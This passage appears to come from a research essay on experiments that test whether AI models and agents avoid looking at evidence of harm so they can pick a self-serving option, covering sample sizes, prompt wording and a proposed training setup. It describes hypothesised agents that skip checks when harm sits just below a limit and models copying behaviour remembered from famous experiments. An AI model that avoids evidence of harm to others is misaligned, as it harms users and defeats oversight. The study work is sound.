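Depending on the prompt, the model will receive instructions to maximise its own payoff, to follow fairness norms or to expect outside observers to judge its decision, but no prompt will include instructions on whether to look. A group of human decision-makers, added in March 2026, will play with three different sets of payoffs, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments in advance. In April 2026, Hua still listed the study as in development, with an end date of December 31.

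The design fills the main gap in SAFE by including a baseline, but the number of runs is small. Hua plans 40 runs per combination of prompt and condition, and will add another 40 if the first results differ by at least 10 percentage points or are ambiguous. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 40 is about 11 points when rates are near 50%. Hua would need about 160 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 15.6 points, the average effect in people. The experiment should also use many different wordings, because repeating one prompt measures only how a model responds to that prompt.

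A null result would be hard to interpret. The model will never receive the money, so it may have no reason to prefer the selfish option. Telling it to maximise its payoff gives it a reason, but it could then look and still choose that option. A model may also recognise a famous experiment from its training data and copy the behaviour described there as right.

Researchers could test this more directly by training an agent. They could reward it for its earnings, enforce a belief-threshold constraint and let it look without penalty. The harm should affect someone else but not the agent's score. In SAFE, the model loses 150 points for a failed launch, so looking is often in its own interest and may not reflect concern for the users.

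The agent should then look less often when its estimate of harm is just below the limit than when it is just above it. A merely inattentive agent would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. Replacing the limit with a large enough penalty for harm should also make the agent resume looking, provided it keeps training under the new rule.

Repeating the training from several starting points would help show whether avoidance develops reliably or only by chance. Researchers could also test the trained agents on longer tasks in which no prompt mentions the evidence, since agents doing real work are seldom asked whether to check.
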